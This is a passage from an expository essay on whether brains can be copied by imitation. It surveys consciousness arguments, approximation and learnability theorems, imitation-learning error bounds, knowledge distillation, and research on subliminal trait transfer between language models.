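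Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, uses mixtures of evolved and engineered material to argue that nobody can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Seth himself describes "anthrobots", clusters of human windpipe cells that organise themselves and move around, although the cells normally stay in place. These cases make it harder to say what counts as alive, but they don't show that anything non-living is conscious, since nobody knows whether the clusters feel anything.

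### Block and the "meat machines"

Ned Block's China brain thought experiment cast doubt on the idea that the right organisation is enough for experience. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, released in 2025 and printed in 2026, he asks what else might be needed.

Block distinguishes a role from its realizer, the physical mechanism that fills the role. A thing has the role of being fragile, for example, if it breaks when struck. The realizer in a wine glass is the arrangement of its molecules, and in a biscuit it is something else. Similarly, a brain may carry out computations, but it does so through biological mechanisms that are not themselves computations. Every creature we confidently regard as conscious has both. Functionalists think the computations produce experience, and Block thinks functionalists have neglected the possibility that the mechanisms are necessary too.

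According to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blogger's critical summary of Block's paper, one of Block's candidates is the brain's chemical signalling. Most neurons communicate by releasing chemicals, which can make the receiving neuron less likely to fire and play a part in learning. Block admits that some purely electrical connections can also inhibit a neuron. He concludes that if biology is crucial, we need a breakthrough to explain why, and that we are less likely to make one if we don't see the need for it.

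The blogger objects that each of these mechanisms has its own causal role at a lower level, so anything else that filled that role should work just as well. Block answers that anyone who keeps asking what carries out a computation will eventually reach something that isn't a computation, unless the universe itself is made of information. That seems right, but a laptop also has non-computational physics at the bottom. Block still has to explain why the brain's physics produces experience and the laptop's does not.

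### Which machines the arguments would exclude

Most of the arguments treat ordinary computers and neuromorphic chips differently. An ordinary computer calculates what neurons would do, while a neuromorphic chip has parts that physically behave somewhat like neurons, for instance by exchanging electrical pulses.

| Argument | What a digital simulation would lack | Could a neuromorphic chip have it? | Could an artificial living system have it? |
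|---|---|---|---|
| Searle's Chinese Room | Understanding (Searle says the same of pain and love) | Only if it has the brain's causal powers | Yes, on the same condition |
| The storm analogy | Nothing in particular, without a further premise | Yes | Yes |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Conscious experience | Not on the version he favours, unless it is also alive; perhaps on weaker versions | Yes |
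| Block's realizers | Conscious experience, if biology is crucial | Only if it has the crucial mechanism | Yes, on the same condition |

None of these arguments shows that a mind could never move to another substrate. They are about uploads that run as programs on ordinary computers, which is what the lo-fi proposals describe. If Searle or Block is right, the same trained network might have no mind on a digital computer and have one on some future chip, while behaving identically on both. (Integrated information theory also makes the hardware decisive, but for reasons that have nothing to do with life.)

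### The functionalist's challenge

Functionalists ask their opponents to name the property that a simulation lacks and to say why it matters. Searle's "causal powers" do not meet this challenge, because he never says what they are. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Two Flavors of Biological Naturalism* (2026), complains that biological naturalists are not always clear about which property computers lack or why it matters. Metabolism and chemical signalling are more specific candidates. But as *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out, a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function, so this difference alone does not show that biology is necessary.

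A property that a simulated mind supposedly lacks either makes a difference to behaviour that a computer cannot reproduce, or it doesn't. Schwitzgebel describes one kind of biological naturalist who thinks it does, on the grounds that consciousness requires some level of sophistication that computers will never reach. A digital copy that did everything the original could do would refute this view.

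If the property makes no such difference, the functionalist can also object that a digital copy without it would still say "my tooth hurts" at the right moments and describe the pain in detail. The functionalist can then ask why we should think the property has anything to do with the pain that people describe. Block's point about the China brain's screams suggests a good answer. If the copy says these words only because engineers trained it to match the person, its words are not evidence of what causes the person to say them.

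Functionalists, like their opponents, still have to say why the property they emphasise matters, because nobody has explained why either the right organisation or metabolism should produce experience.

Experiments will not easily decide between Lane's view and functionalism. If Lane is right, an anaesthetic removes consciousness by disrupting the mitochondria. But the drug also changes how neurons fire, so a functionalist can attribute the loss of consciousness to that change instead. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to remove the mitochondria's electrical fields while keeping every neuron firing exactly as before. But the same firing would produce the same reports of experience, whether or not the patient was having any.

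## Whether one network can match another in principle

The recovery claim is partly mathematical. Imitation can work only if some network behaves as the brain does and training can find that network from records of a practical size. Mathematicians proved around 1990 that suitable networks exist for a very wide range of functions. Finding them is harder, and some results show that it can be infeasible.

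### What the approximation theorems guarantee

In 1989 George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and the team of Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White each published a version of the universal approximation theorem. It concerns a network with one "hidden" layer of units between the inputs and the output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, subtracts a threshold and passes the result through a function σ that rises from a low value to a high one. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs.

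Funahashi and Nakamura (1992), in *Neural Networks, Approximation Theory, and Dynamical Systems*, give Funahashi's version. Let f be a continuous function, and let K be a bounded range of inputs that includes its own edges. Then for any margin of error ε above zero there are a number N of hidden units, weights wᵢⱼ and cᵢ, and thresholds θᵢ such that

|f(x) − Σᵢ cᵢ σ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ − θᵢ)| < ε for every x in K,

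where i runs over the N hidden units and j over the inputs. In words, some network of this kind stays within the chosen margin of f over the whole range. Cybenko's version does not need σ to rise all the way, and Hornik's team allowed it to jump.

A hidden unit with large weights switches from off to on almost in a single step. Ten steps of height 0.1 make a staircase that stays within 0.05 of the line y = x between 0 and 1, and a hundred smaller steps stay within 0.005. Steps up and down can follow any continuous curve in the same way.

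The theorem puts no limit on N. A staircase over ten inputs, with each input's range cut into ten, has ten billion cells. Another network may need far fewer units, but the theorem does not guarantee that one exists. It also gives no method for finding the weights, so training may end with bad ones. And it covers only inputs inside K. The staircase is flat beyond 1, so at x = 2 it still gives 1. The theorem that Catalin Mitelut cited when he said that architecture does not matter has the same limits.

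A brain also has a changing internal state, which this simple network lacks. Funahashi and Nakamura therefore turned to recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, in a result they published in a journal in 1993. The state uᵢ of each unit fades over a time τ and responds to the other units:

duᵢ/dt = −uᵢ/τ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ σ(uⱼ)

Funahashi and Nakamura proved that a recurrent network can approximate any system whose state x(t) changes by a fixed, smooth rule. For any finite time T and margin ε, some network, started in the right state, has output units that stay within ε of x(t) from time 0 to T. Their theorem covers systems that receive no inputs, but a mouse receives them constantly. Later proofs covered systems with inputs, and Adrian Bishop has extended the result to random inputs and unlimited time, under certain assumptions about the system.

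### How large a network one neuron needs

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020; journal version 2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how large an artificial network must be to match a single neuron. The neurons were computer models, not living cells.

The researchers began with the simplest standard model of a neuron, which adds up incoming pulses, lets them fade and fires when the total is high enough. A network with a single hidden unit matched it closely after training on 5,000 seconds of simulated activity. The researchers did not specify which inputs excite the neuron and which inhibit it, but training gave the first group positive weights and the second negative ones. The weights also shrank for older pulses, and the rate at which they shrank showed how fast the neuron's voltage decays. In this case, learning from inputs and outputs recovered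 part of the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

A detailed model of a large, branching cell from a rat's cortex was much harder to match. The researchers searched many ordinary networks without finding a good fit, but succeeded with a network of seven layers, each with 128 channels, that takes a stretch of past input. On new input patterns, it accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage. It scored 0.9911 for predicting pulses, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This score is the chance that the network rates a random millisecond with a pulse above a random millisecond without one. It makes the predictions look slightly better than they are, because pulses are rare. If a cell fires once a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent adds about two false pulses every second.

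Beniaguev and colleagues traced most of the difficulty to NMDA receptors, channels at the synapses whose effect depends on what neighbouring synapses are doing. According to ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, an article from the researchers' own institute, matching the cell takes about 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons. At that rate, copying all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 50 to 80 trillion units. This is probably an overestimate, because the researchers fed the cell random inputs and, according to ELSC, nobody yet knows how much of the cell's ability the brain uses. A network that imitates a whole animal also doesn't have to imitate each cell. But the network could match only what the computer model of the cell included, so the experiment doesn't address Rosa Cao's worry about nitric oxide and other signals that such models omit.

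### Functions that nobody can feasibly learn

Some functions are easy to carry out but practically impossible to learn from examples. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved this for Boolean formulae and finite automata, assuming that certain well-known ciphers are secure. A Boolean formula combines yes-or-no inputs with "and", "or" and "not". A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states, such as a two-state switch that tracks whether a count is odd or even.

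The ciphers have a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and a secret key, which is needed to unscramble it.

1. Anyone can scramble messages of their own with the public key, and so collect as many pairs of scrambled and original messages as they like.
2. Suppose a learning program could study these pairs and then unscramble new messages.
3. It would have broken the cipher without the secret key.
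4. So if the cipher is secure, no program can learn to unscramble messages in a reasonable time, even though someone who has the key can write down a fairly small formula that does it.

The result holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, including a neural network. The approximation theorem guarantees that a network for unscrambling exists, but Kearns and Valiant's theorem implies that nobody can find it from examples. Alan Turing used a similar idea when he challenged people to predict the replies of his small Manchester program.

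A learner that can choose its own inputs sometimes does better than one that only watches. Such a learner can efficiently learn a single finite automaton, which supports the advice to stimulate neurons as well as record them. But Angluin and a co-author showed in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that choosing inputs is not enough to efficiently learn Boolean formulae, or networks of on-off units with a fixed number of layers. Those results also rest on cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring certain large numbers.

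These theorems are about the hardest functions in each class. There is little reason to think that a mouse's behaviour is one of them, because it wasn't designed to be hard to infer, as a cipher's key is. A person who had memorised a secret key could decrypt messages with pencil and paper, and a copy trained only on the messages and answers would not learn to do this, but the skill would be a very small part of the person. The theorems rule out a general proof that imitation always works, but they leave open whether it works for brains.

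### Small errors in a chaotic system

A network that has learned a system's rule almost perfectly may still drift away from the system. Funahashi and Nakamura's proof uses a limit on this drift. If two systems start in the same state, and their rules never differ by as much as ε, then after time t the gap between them is at most

(ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1),

where L limits how fast nearby states can separate. With L equal to 1 per second and ε equal to one millionth, the limit reaches 1 after about 13.8 seconds.

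In a stable system, the actual gap stays far below this limit. In a chaotic system, nearby states separate exponentially until the gap is as large as the system's normal range of behaviour. At a growth rate of 1 per second, making the copy a thousand times more accurate keeps it close to the original for only about seven more seconds. To stay close for an hour, it would need an initial error of about 10⁻¹⁵⁶³.

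A theorem about finite time guarantees that an accurate enough network exists for any T, but for a chaotic system no real measurement could supply that network's weights. *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction* (2024) reports that a recurrent "student" network trained to predict the next step of a "teacher" network's activity may fail to predict the teacher's later activity, even if it has recovered the teacher's connections well.

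### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An imitator has a further problem because its actions affect which situations it meets next. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a network trained to copy recordings of an expert chooses the wrong action with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert encounters. With ε = 0.001, we might expect Tε = 1 mistake over T = 1,000 steps.

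But a single mistake can take the network into a situation that the recordings never covered, where it may make another, and so on to the end. If each step costs at most 1, Ross and Bagnell's bound on the extra cost is

T²ε = 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000.

At this length, the network could be wrong at every step and still meet the guarantee, so the guarantee is useless. The network's actual performance depends on how easily it recovers from its mistakes.

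| What follows a mistake | Expected mistakes in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the next step is unaffected | 1 |
| Every answer is wrong until another slip puts it right | About 284 |
| The network never recovers | About 368 |
| The most that the bound allows | 1,000 |

The figure of 284 comes from a formula in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). The figure applies to a copy of the odd-even switch that slips once in a thousand seconds on average, because after one slip the switch stays wrong until it slips again.

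Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner adds those answers to its training data. If the network then errs with probability ε in its own situations, the bound becomes uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, and the bound for 1,000 steps is one mistake. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train programs that steered a car in a racing game and played *Super Mario Bros.*, and the method did better than earlier ones.

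Greg Egan's jewel was not trained this way, because its teacher corrected it only in situations the brain had reached. To train the virtual mouse this way, researchers would have to put the real mouse in situations its virtual twin had reached by mistake and film what it did. They could do some of this, but only while the mouse was alive.

#### The reply of 2024

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argued in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain copying from recordings of an expert is less fragile than people had thought. They studied networks that give a probability to each possible action and are trained with the "log loss", which is −ln p when the network gave probability p to the expert's action. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Engineers train language models the same way.

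Their proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. Until the copy and the expert first disagree, they are in exactly the same situation. So the chance that they disagree at some point is the same whether the expert or the copy is in control, and errors measured on the expert's recordings do not multiply when the copy takes over. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, the extra cost is at most

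8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the largest possible cost of a run, |Π| is the number of rules the learner chooses from, and n is the number of recorded runs. T does not appear. If there are a million candidate rules and δ is 0.01, about 15,300 recordings bring the extra cost below 1 per cent of R. For runs of 1,000 steps, where R is 1,000 mistakes, that means at most ten mistakes on average. The older analysis required about a thousand times as many recordings.

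This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. A network that errs once in a thousand steps can still fail badly, but training on enough complete recordings will make errors much rarer. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking body and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the copies worse.

The theorem's conditions matter for copying an animal. The expert's true rule must be among the candidates, and the result is independent of T only if the network uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. The recorded runs must also be independent, but each day of a mouse's life depends on the days before it. For a network with a million weights of eight bits each, the same formula gives more than four billion recordings. Networks often learn from far less data than such formulas require, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the data needed grow with the length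 of a run than for estimating the amount. If the expert acts partly at random, as animals seem to, halving the error can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. In the worst case, the number needed again grows with the square of T.

#### Pressing a key and moving a muscle

The favorable results apply mainly to discrete actions, such as pressing a key or choosing a word. A network can choose exactly the right key but can only approximate a muscle's force. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that with continuous actions an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves.

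The proof uses two possible bodies, each with its own expert controller. Each controller keeps its own body steady but would make the other unstable. The recordings are too few to show which pair produced them, so an imitator that copies the expert's responses closely will destabilise one of the two bodies. No training method avoids this if the imitator has to be smooth and respond in a fixed way to its current state.

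The imitator can avoid this problem by planning several actions at a time or choosing at random between different strategies. Recordings that cover enough variety also help, even with plain copying, so film of a mouse that stumbles and recovers would be more useful than film of one that never stumbles. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both kinds of remedy. The proof also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the body responds to commands. Jacob Cannell's plan includes a simulated mouse body, which would supply that knowledge if it were accurate enough.

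### The same life or the same kind of life

Since small errors grow, no copy of a brain could match the original's exact behavior for long. Turing's looser standard is more reasonable. It requires the copy to do each thing as often as the original would in the same circumstances. Weather models meet a similar standard when they predict the climate correctly but not the date of each storm.

Foster and colleagues' theory supports this standard, because part of it applies to experts that act at random. It limits the distance between two distributions over whole runs. If p and q are the probabilities that the expert and the copy give to each possible run, the distance is

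D² = Σ(√p − √q)²,

which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have nothing in common. Suppose a mouse turns left at each fork in a maze half of the time. A perfect copy also turns left half of the time, so D² is 0, although the two will disagree at about half of the forks. If a worse copy turns left 60 per cent of the time, D² is only about 0.01 at one fork, but over 100 independent forks it is about 0.8. The standard allows individual choices to differ, but it is strict about small, persistent biases.

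Describing behaviour as random can also hide ignorance of its causes. A mouse's turns may look random only because they depend on its memory of where it last found food, which the recording omits. A network that turned left half of the time would match the recorded frequencies but lack that memory. The copy has to match how this particular mouse behaves given its own past, and a single life contains few repetitions from which to estimate that.

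### When behaviour reveals the connections

For some networks, outputs determine the weights almost completely. In the network with one hidden layer, changing the order of the hidden units leaves the sum the same. If σ is symmetric about zero, so that σ(−z) = −σ(z), then reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit, and of its threshold, also changes nothing. With ten hidden units, these changes give

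10! × 2¹⁰ ≈ 3.7 billion

settings of the weights that compute the same function. For a standard choice of σ, the function called tanh, they are the only such settings, provided that no unit is redundant. Somebody who knew the output for every input could then in principle work out all the weights, apart from order and sign. Such a network is "identifiable up to symmetries". Redundancy destroys this. If two units have identical incoming weights and thresholds, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, and no amount of data will reveal how it is divided between them. The extra states of the four-state counter are hidden for a similar reason.

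Neuroscientists never have every output for every input, and usually record only a few of the neurons. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects models fitted to the recordings. They built two artificial teacher networks that keep a running total of a signal. One holds the total in a self-sustaining pattern of activity, while the other passes it down a chain of activity patterns. They then fitted a student model to 5 per cent of each teacher's neurons.

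Both students matched the recorded activity very well, but both appeared to use a self-sustaining pattern, so the student trained on the chain had the wrong mechanism. It had few units, so it could produce a long memory only through self-sustaining activity. This could matter for a copy, because the chain loses its memory once the signal reaches the end, while the student might go on remembering. For the simpler case of linear networks driven by random noise, Qian and colleagues showed that the teacher's connections can be recovered from a long enough recording of every neuron.

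Recording every neuron at once may not be necessary. Simeon (2026), in *A Covariance-Based Approach with Granger-Causality Refinement*, combines recordings of different groups of neurons, based on how strongly each pair's activity varied together. The method reconstructed the connections of artificial networks modelled on small brain circuits, and stimulating the neurons helped identify those connections.

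Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, gave the student the teacher's connectome (its wiring) but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds. The teachers were artificial recurrent networks, including two built from fly connectomes, one for a circuit that controls movement in the larva and one for the adult's sense of which way it is facing. Training adjusted the student's neuron properties until it matched the activity of a few recorded neurons in the teacher. The researchers then checked its predictions for the unrecorded neurons.

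Given the connectome, a small number of recordings was enough to predict the unrecorded neurons well above chance, but the predictions failed without it. This may be because the connectome leaves far fewer unknowns. A network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million connections, but only 2,000 unknown properties if each neuron has two. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. If the activity of a thousand neurons rises and falls together, recording one of them reveals a good deal about the rest.

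This is the best evidence here for combining scans with imitation, as the mouse plan does. But "well above chance" is far short of a complete match, and the teachers and students were all artificial networks. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes how researchers fill the gaps in a real wiring diagram. They use the chemical they think a neuron releases to infer whether its connections excite or inhibit, and the number of synapses to estimate how strong each connection is. A student built from a real brain scan would inherit the errors in both estimates.

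## What distillation carries from one network to another

When the teacher is an artificial network instead of a brain, researchers can query it as often as they like and inspect every connection afterwards. Distillation between networks is therefore the easiest test of the recovery claim. If a student cannot recover another network's learned software from unlimited answers, it is unlikely to recover a mouse's from film.

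### How the method works

Averaging the predictions of many networks usually gives better answers than any one of them, but running them all takes a lot of computation. Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed that a single small model could learn to reproduce the whole group's outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) generalised the idea in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and called it distillation. They thought researchers were slow to explore it because people identify a network's knowledge with its connection values, which makes it hard to see how the knowledge could survive a change of form. They suggested thinking of knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs. The lo-fi upload applies the same idea to brains.

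A network that classifies pictures gives each possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of answer i, its probability is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T, the "temperature", is normally 1. Suppose a teacher looks at a handwritten 2 and considers three answers.

| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.946 | 0.569 |
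| 3 | 2 | 0.047 | 0.269 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.163 |

The teacher's probabilities for the wrong answers show that this 2 looks more like a 3 than like a 7. Training changes each of the student's scores in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the teacher's, so at T = 1 these probabilities are too small to have much effect. A student that gave 7 a probability of zero would be off by only 0.006 at T = 1, but by 0.163 at T = 4, which is large enough for training to correct.

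Distillation then has four steps.

1. Engineers train the teacher in the ordinary way.
2. They show it a set of pictures, which need no labels, and record its probabilities at a high temperature. These are the "soft targets".
3. They train the student to give the same probabilities at the same temperature.
4. They set the student's temperature back to 1 and use it.

Hinton and his co-authors compared networks on a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74.

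They then removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. The student still recognised most of the 3s in the test, but it missed 133 out of 1,010, mainly because it had learned that 3 was almost never the answer. After the researchers raised its score for 3 by a fixed amount, it missed only 14, or 98.6 per cent correct. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's judgements of how much other digits resembled one. However, the researchers used the test results to choose the size of the correction, so it depended on outside information.

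A mouse's behaviour doesn't provide soft targets, because film can show that the mouse turned left but not that it had a 40 per cent chance of turning right. A single life contains too few repetitions to estimate that chance. Brain recordings might reveal some of the mouse's uncertainty, and a person can report being unsure.

Engineers now widely use distillation to build smaller language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that estimates a student's performance from the computing power spent on it and on its teacher. If a good teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of computing that grows with the size of the student. In a newer variant, the student writes a passage and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next word. This works like DAgger and is hard to do with an animal for the same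 reason.

### Good students that disagree with their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured a student's performance separately from its fidelity to its teacher. With a small network and simple handwritten digits, a student of identical design agreed with its teacher on over 99 per cent of test pictures. With a larger network and small photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80 per cent, even after the researchers added many artificial pictures to the training set. In another experiment, the teacher was a group of five networks, and the best of several training methods reached 86 per cent agreement. Some students were more accurate than their teachers, which is possible only if the copy is imperfect.

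Even these figures overstate how much a student learns from its particular teacher, because two networks that are each right 95 per cent of the time must agree on at least 90 per cent of pictures, whether or not one learned from the other. Stanton and his colleagues therefore trained more students to copy a different teacher. These often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did, so much of what the students had learned was how to classify pictures, which any competent teacher could have taught them. The same comparison would be useful for a virtual mouse, because if it predicts the mouse it was copied from no better than it predicts other mice, it is a model of mice in general.

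The students fell short of their teachers mainly because training failed to find the right weights. They had enough capacity, and more data helped only a little. In a simplified experiment, a student agreed with its teacher on 79 per cent of the pictures it had trained on, and training it more than sixteen times as long raised this only to 83 per cent. The student had the same design as its teacher, so the teacher's weights would have been a perfect solution. The approximation theorems likewise show that a solution exists without showing how to find it.

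The problem was solved by starting the student with enough of the teacher's finished weights. The researchers started some students from a mixture of these and random weights. A mixture with 25 per cent of the teacher's weights did not help, but with 37.5 per cent the student reached nearly 100 per cent agreement. Giving the student the weights that the teacher had *before* training made no difference to agreement, which was about 77 per cent either way. The success with the 37.5 per cent mixture gives some support to the proposal to make an inexact structural copy of a brain first and then correct it by distillation. But the student needed the teacher's design as well as a good part of its learned weights, and nobody knows whether the errors in a brain scan would do as little harm as the random weights did.

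Later work has softened these conclusions without overturning them. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that the students that gain most from distillation also tend to match their teachers best, although none matches perfectly. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared 30 teacher-student pairs on a particle-physics task. Distillation cut the difference between their probabilities by more than half on average, and students picked up some of their teachers' mistakes. Although this is a defect in a physics tool, a copy of a person ought to reproduce that person's mistakes.

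Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, trained some student networks to match a teacher network's internal activity and others to match its outputs. The students trained on internal activity ended up closer to the teacher's output probabilities. This result comes from one family of image networks, but it is a reason to expect that training a copy on brain recordings would make it resemble the original more closely in behaviour as well as internally.

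### Abilities that the teacher does not show

People have many abilities that they seldom or never use, and a copy trained on their outputs may lack those abilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied this with small language models. They trained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages. One student began as a copy of the bilingual model, the other with random weights.

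Both students came to match the teacher almost perfectly. The researchers then trained all three models on Korean. The student that had once been bilingual learned quickly, while the other was about as slow as the English-only teacher. The first student had therefore retained Korean in some form that did not show in its outputs.

The researchers also suppressed the bilingual model's Korean with standard methods, then distilled the result into a new network with random weights. The suppressed model soon recovered its Korean when retrained. The new network learned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on Korean. They got the same result when they suppressed multiplication and division in a model that could do arithmetic.

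These systems were not input-output equivalent in the full sense before the lessons, because the possible input histories of a system that learns include lessons. The students matched the teacher only while nobody was training them. Comparing a copied mouse or person with the original on the day of the upload would miss this kind of difference.

Someone who spoke Korean as a small child and has not used it since may relearn it faster than a beginner. If so, a faithful copy of that person should too, but a network trained on recordings of the person's adult life in English probably would not. The comparison is imperfect because Lee and colleagues deliberately suppressed Korean almost completely in their network, whereas a person's childhood Korean may still affect their accent or choice of words.

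The student's starting weights mattered here as well. The more the researchers damaged the suppressed model's weights before starting a student from them, the more slowly the student relearned. This suited their goal of removing dangerous abilities from AI systems. Someone trying to preserve a mind would want to keep its abilities, which is another reason to start from a scan.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

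In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also acquire traits that its training data do not appear to contain, which they called subliminal learning. In the main experiment, they instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait from the lists, then trained a second copy of the original model on them. This student tended to choose the owl when asked about its favourite animal.

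*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeats a simpler experiment of Cloud's. The teacher and student begin with the same random weights. Each has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits. Its training targets only the ten digit outputs, but the extra outputs also change because they share most of the network with them. The student then learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on pictures of random noise. It sees no digits or labels during training. Over 100 runs, the student recognised an average of 55 per cent of digits, compared with about 10 per cent expected from guessing.

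#### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains this for a single small step of training. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work through a similar argument for the digit experiment. Suppose the teacher's step changes its weights by Δ, in the direction that reduces its error on some task most steeply. On unrelated inputs, its outputs change by about JΔ, where J records how much each output depends on each weight. A student with the same starting weights now takes a small step to match those outputs. If training minimises the squared difference, this step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and it changes the student's error on the teacher's task by an amount proportional to

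−Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = −|JΔ|².

Since a square is never negative, the student's error on the task can fall or stay the same, but cannot rise.

A network with two weights, u and v, shows how this works. Its task output is u + v, and its unrelated output is 2u − v. The teacher learns to raise the task output by adding 0.1 to each weight, which also raises the unrelated output by 0.1. To match the teacher, a student with the same starting weights has to raise its own unrelated output by 0.1. The smallest change that does this raises u by 0.04 and lowers v by 0.02. The student's task output then rises by 0.02, a tenth of the teacher's improvement, although nobody trained it on the task.

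If the student had started with u one unit higher, its unrelated output would be 1.9 too high. Training would then lower u by 0.76 and raise v by 0.38, making the task output *fall* by 0.38. The difference between the two networks' outputs now reflects their different starting weights as well as what the teacher learned. The theorem therefore requires teacher and student to start from the same weights, or very nearly the same.

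The theorem covers only one training step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora found that 78 per cent of the student's updates still helped with digit recognition, though only very slightly. When they removed the part of each update that helped with digits, the student matched the teacher's extra outputs just as well but recognised only 10 per cent of digits.

#### How much can pass

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that skills can pass this way too. They trained a language model, the teacher, to count how often a letter appears in a list of words, and collected its answers to 11,000 ordinary requests, leaving out any that mentioned counting letters or spelling. They then trained a student, built from the same original model, on these answers. Its letter-counting accuracy rose from 27 to 60 per cent, compared with the teacher's 95 per cent.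 A control student trained on the original model's answers did not improve.

Different conditions may explain why this seems to conflict with the loss of Korean in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Dubiński's teacher could perform the skill, and its student shared its original weights. Lee and colleagues had suppressed their teacher's Korean, and the students that lost it began with random weights.

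Several studies suggest that the hidden signal depends on details specific to one network. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in roughly one direction, and that the student learns nearly the same shift. Different models represent concepts by different directions, which would explain why Cloud's team failed to pass the owl preference from one company's model to another's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights strengthens the effect, as one would expect if the signal travels through accidental connections. The effect is also unreliable. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), it can vanish if the student's standing instructions change after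 training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often gain a preference for something similar to the teacher's favourite, sometimes a stronger one than for the favourite itself.

Transfer does not strictly require shared starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used lists of numbers to pass animal preferences between small language models that differed in starting weights, order of training data, size or design. But the effect was usually much weaker. They counted a transfer as clear when a student's preference exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of runs passed this test, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and data order differed, 19 per cent passed, with a typical gain of 0.8 points.

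Transfer between different models was stronger when the student had access to the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. But much of the signal was then explicit, because the teacher gave animal names higher probabilities than usual even though the text mentioned no animals. When Tang and colleagues left those names out of the comparison between a small teacher and a larger student, almost nothing transferred.

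#### What this means for a brain

The theorem does not apply to a brain and an artificial network, because they share no starting weights and have no matching lists of weights to compare. Weak transfer has occurred between unlike networks, but those networks had all learned from human text and used similar vocabularies, so it gives little reason to expect the same from a brain. Someone who copies a brain by imitation should therefore expect to reproduce what the recorded outputs reveal, but should not count on reproducing hidden traits.

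### Whether the copy works the same way inside

Jacob Cannell expects that a network trained to copy a mind's behaviour will recover some of the mind's inner organisation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where training reproduced a network's behaviour but very little of its organisation.

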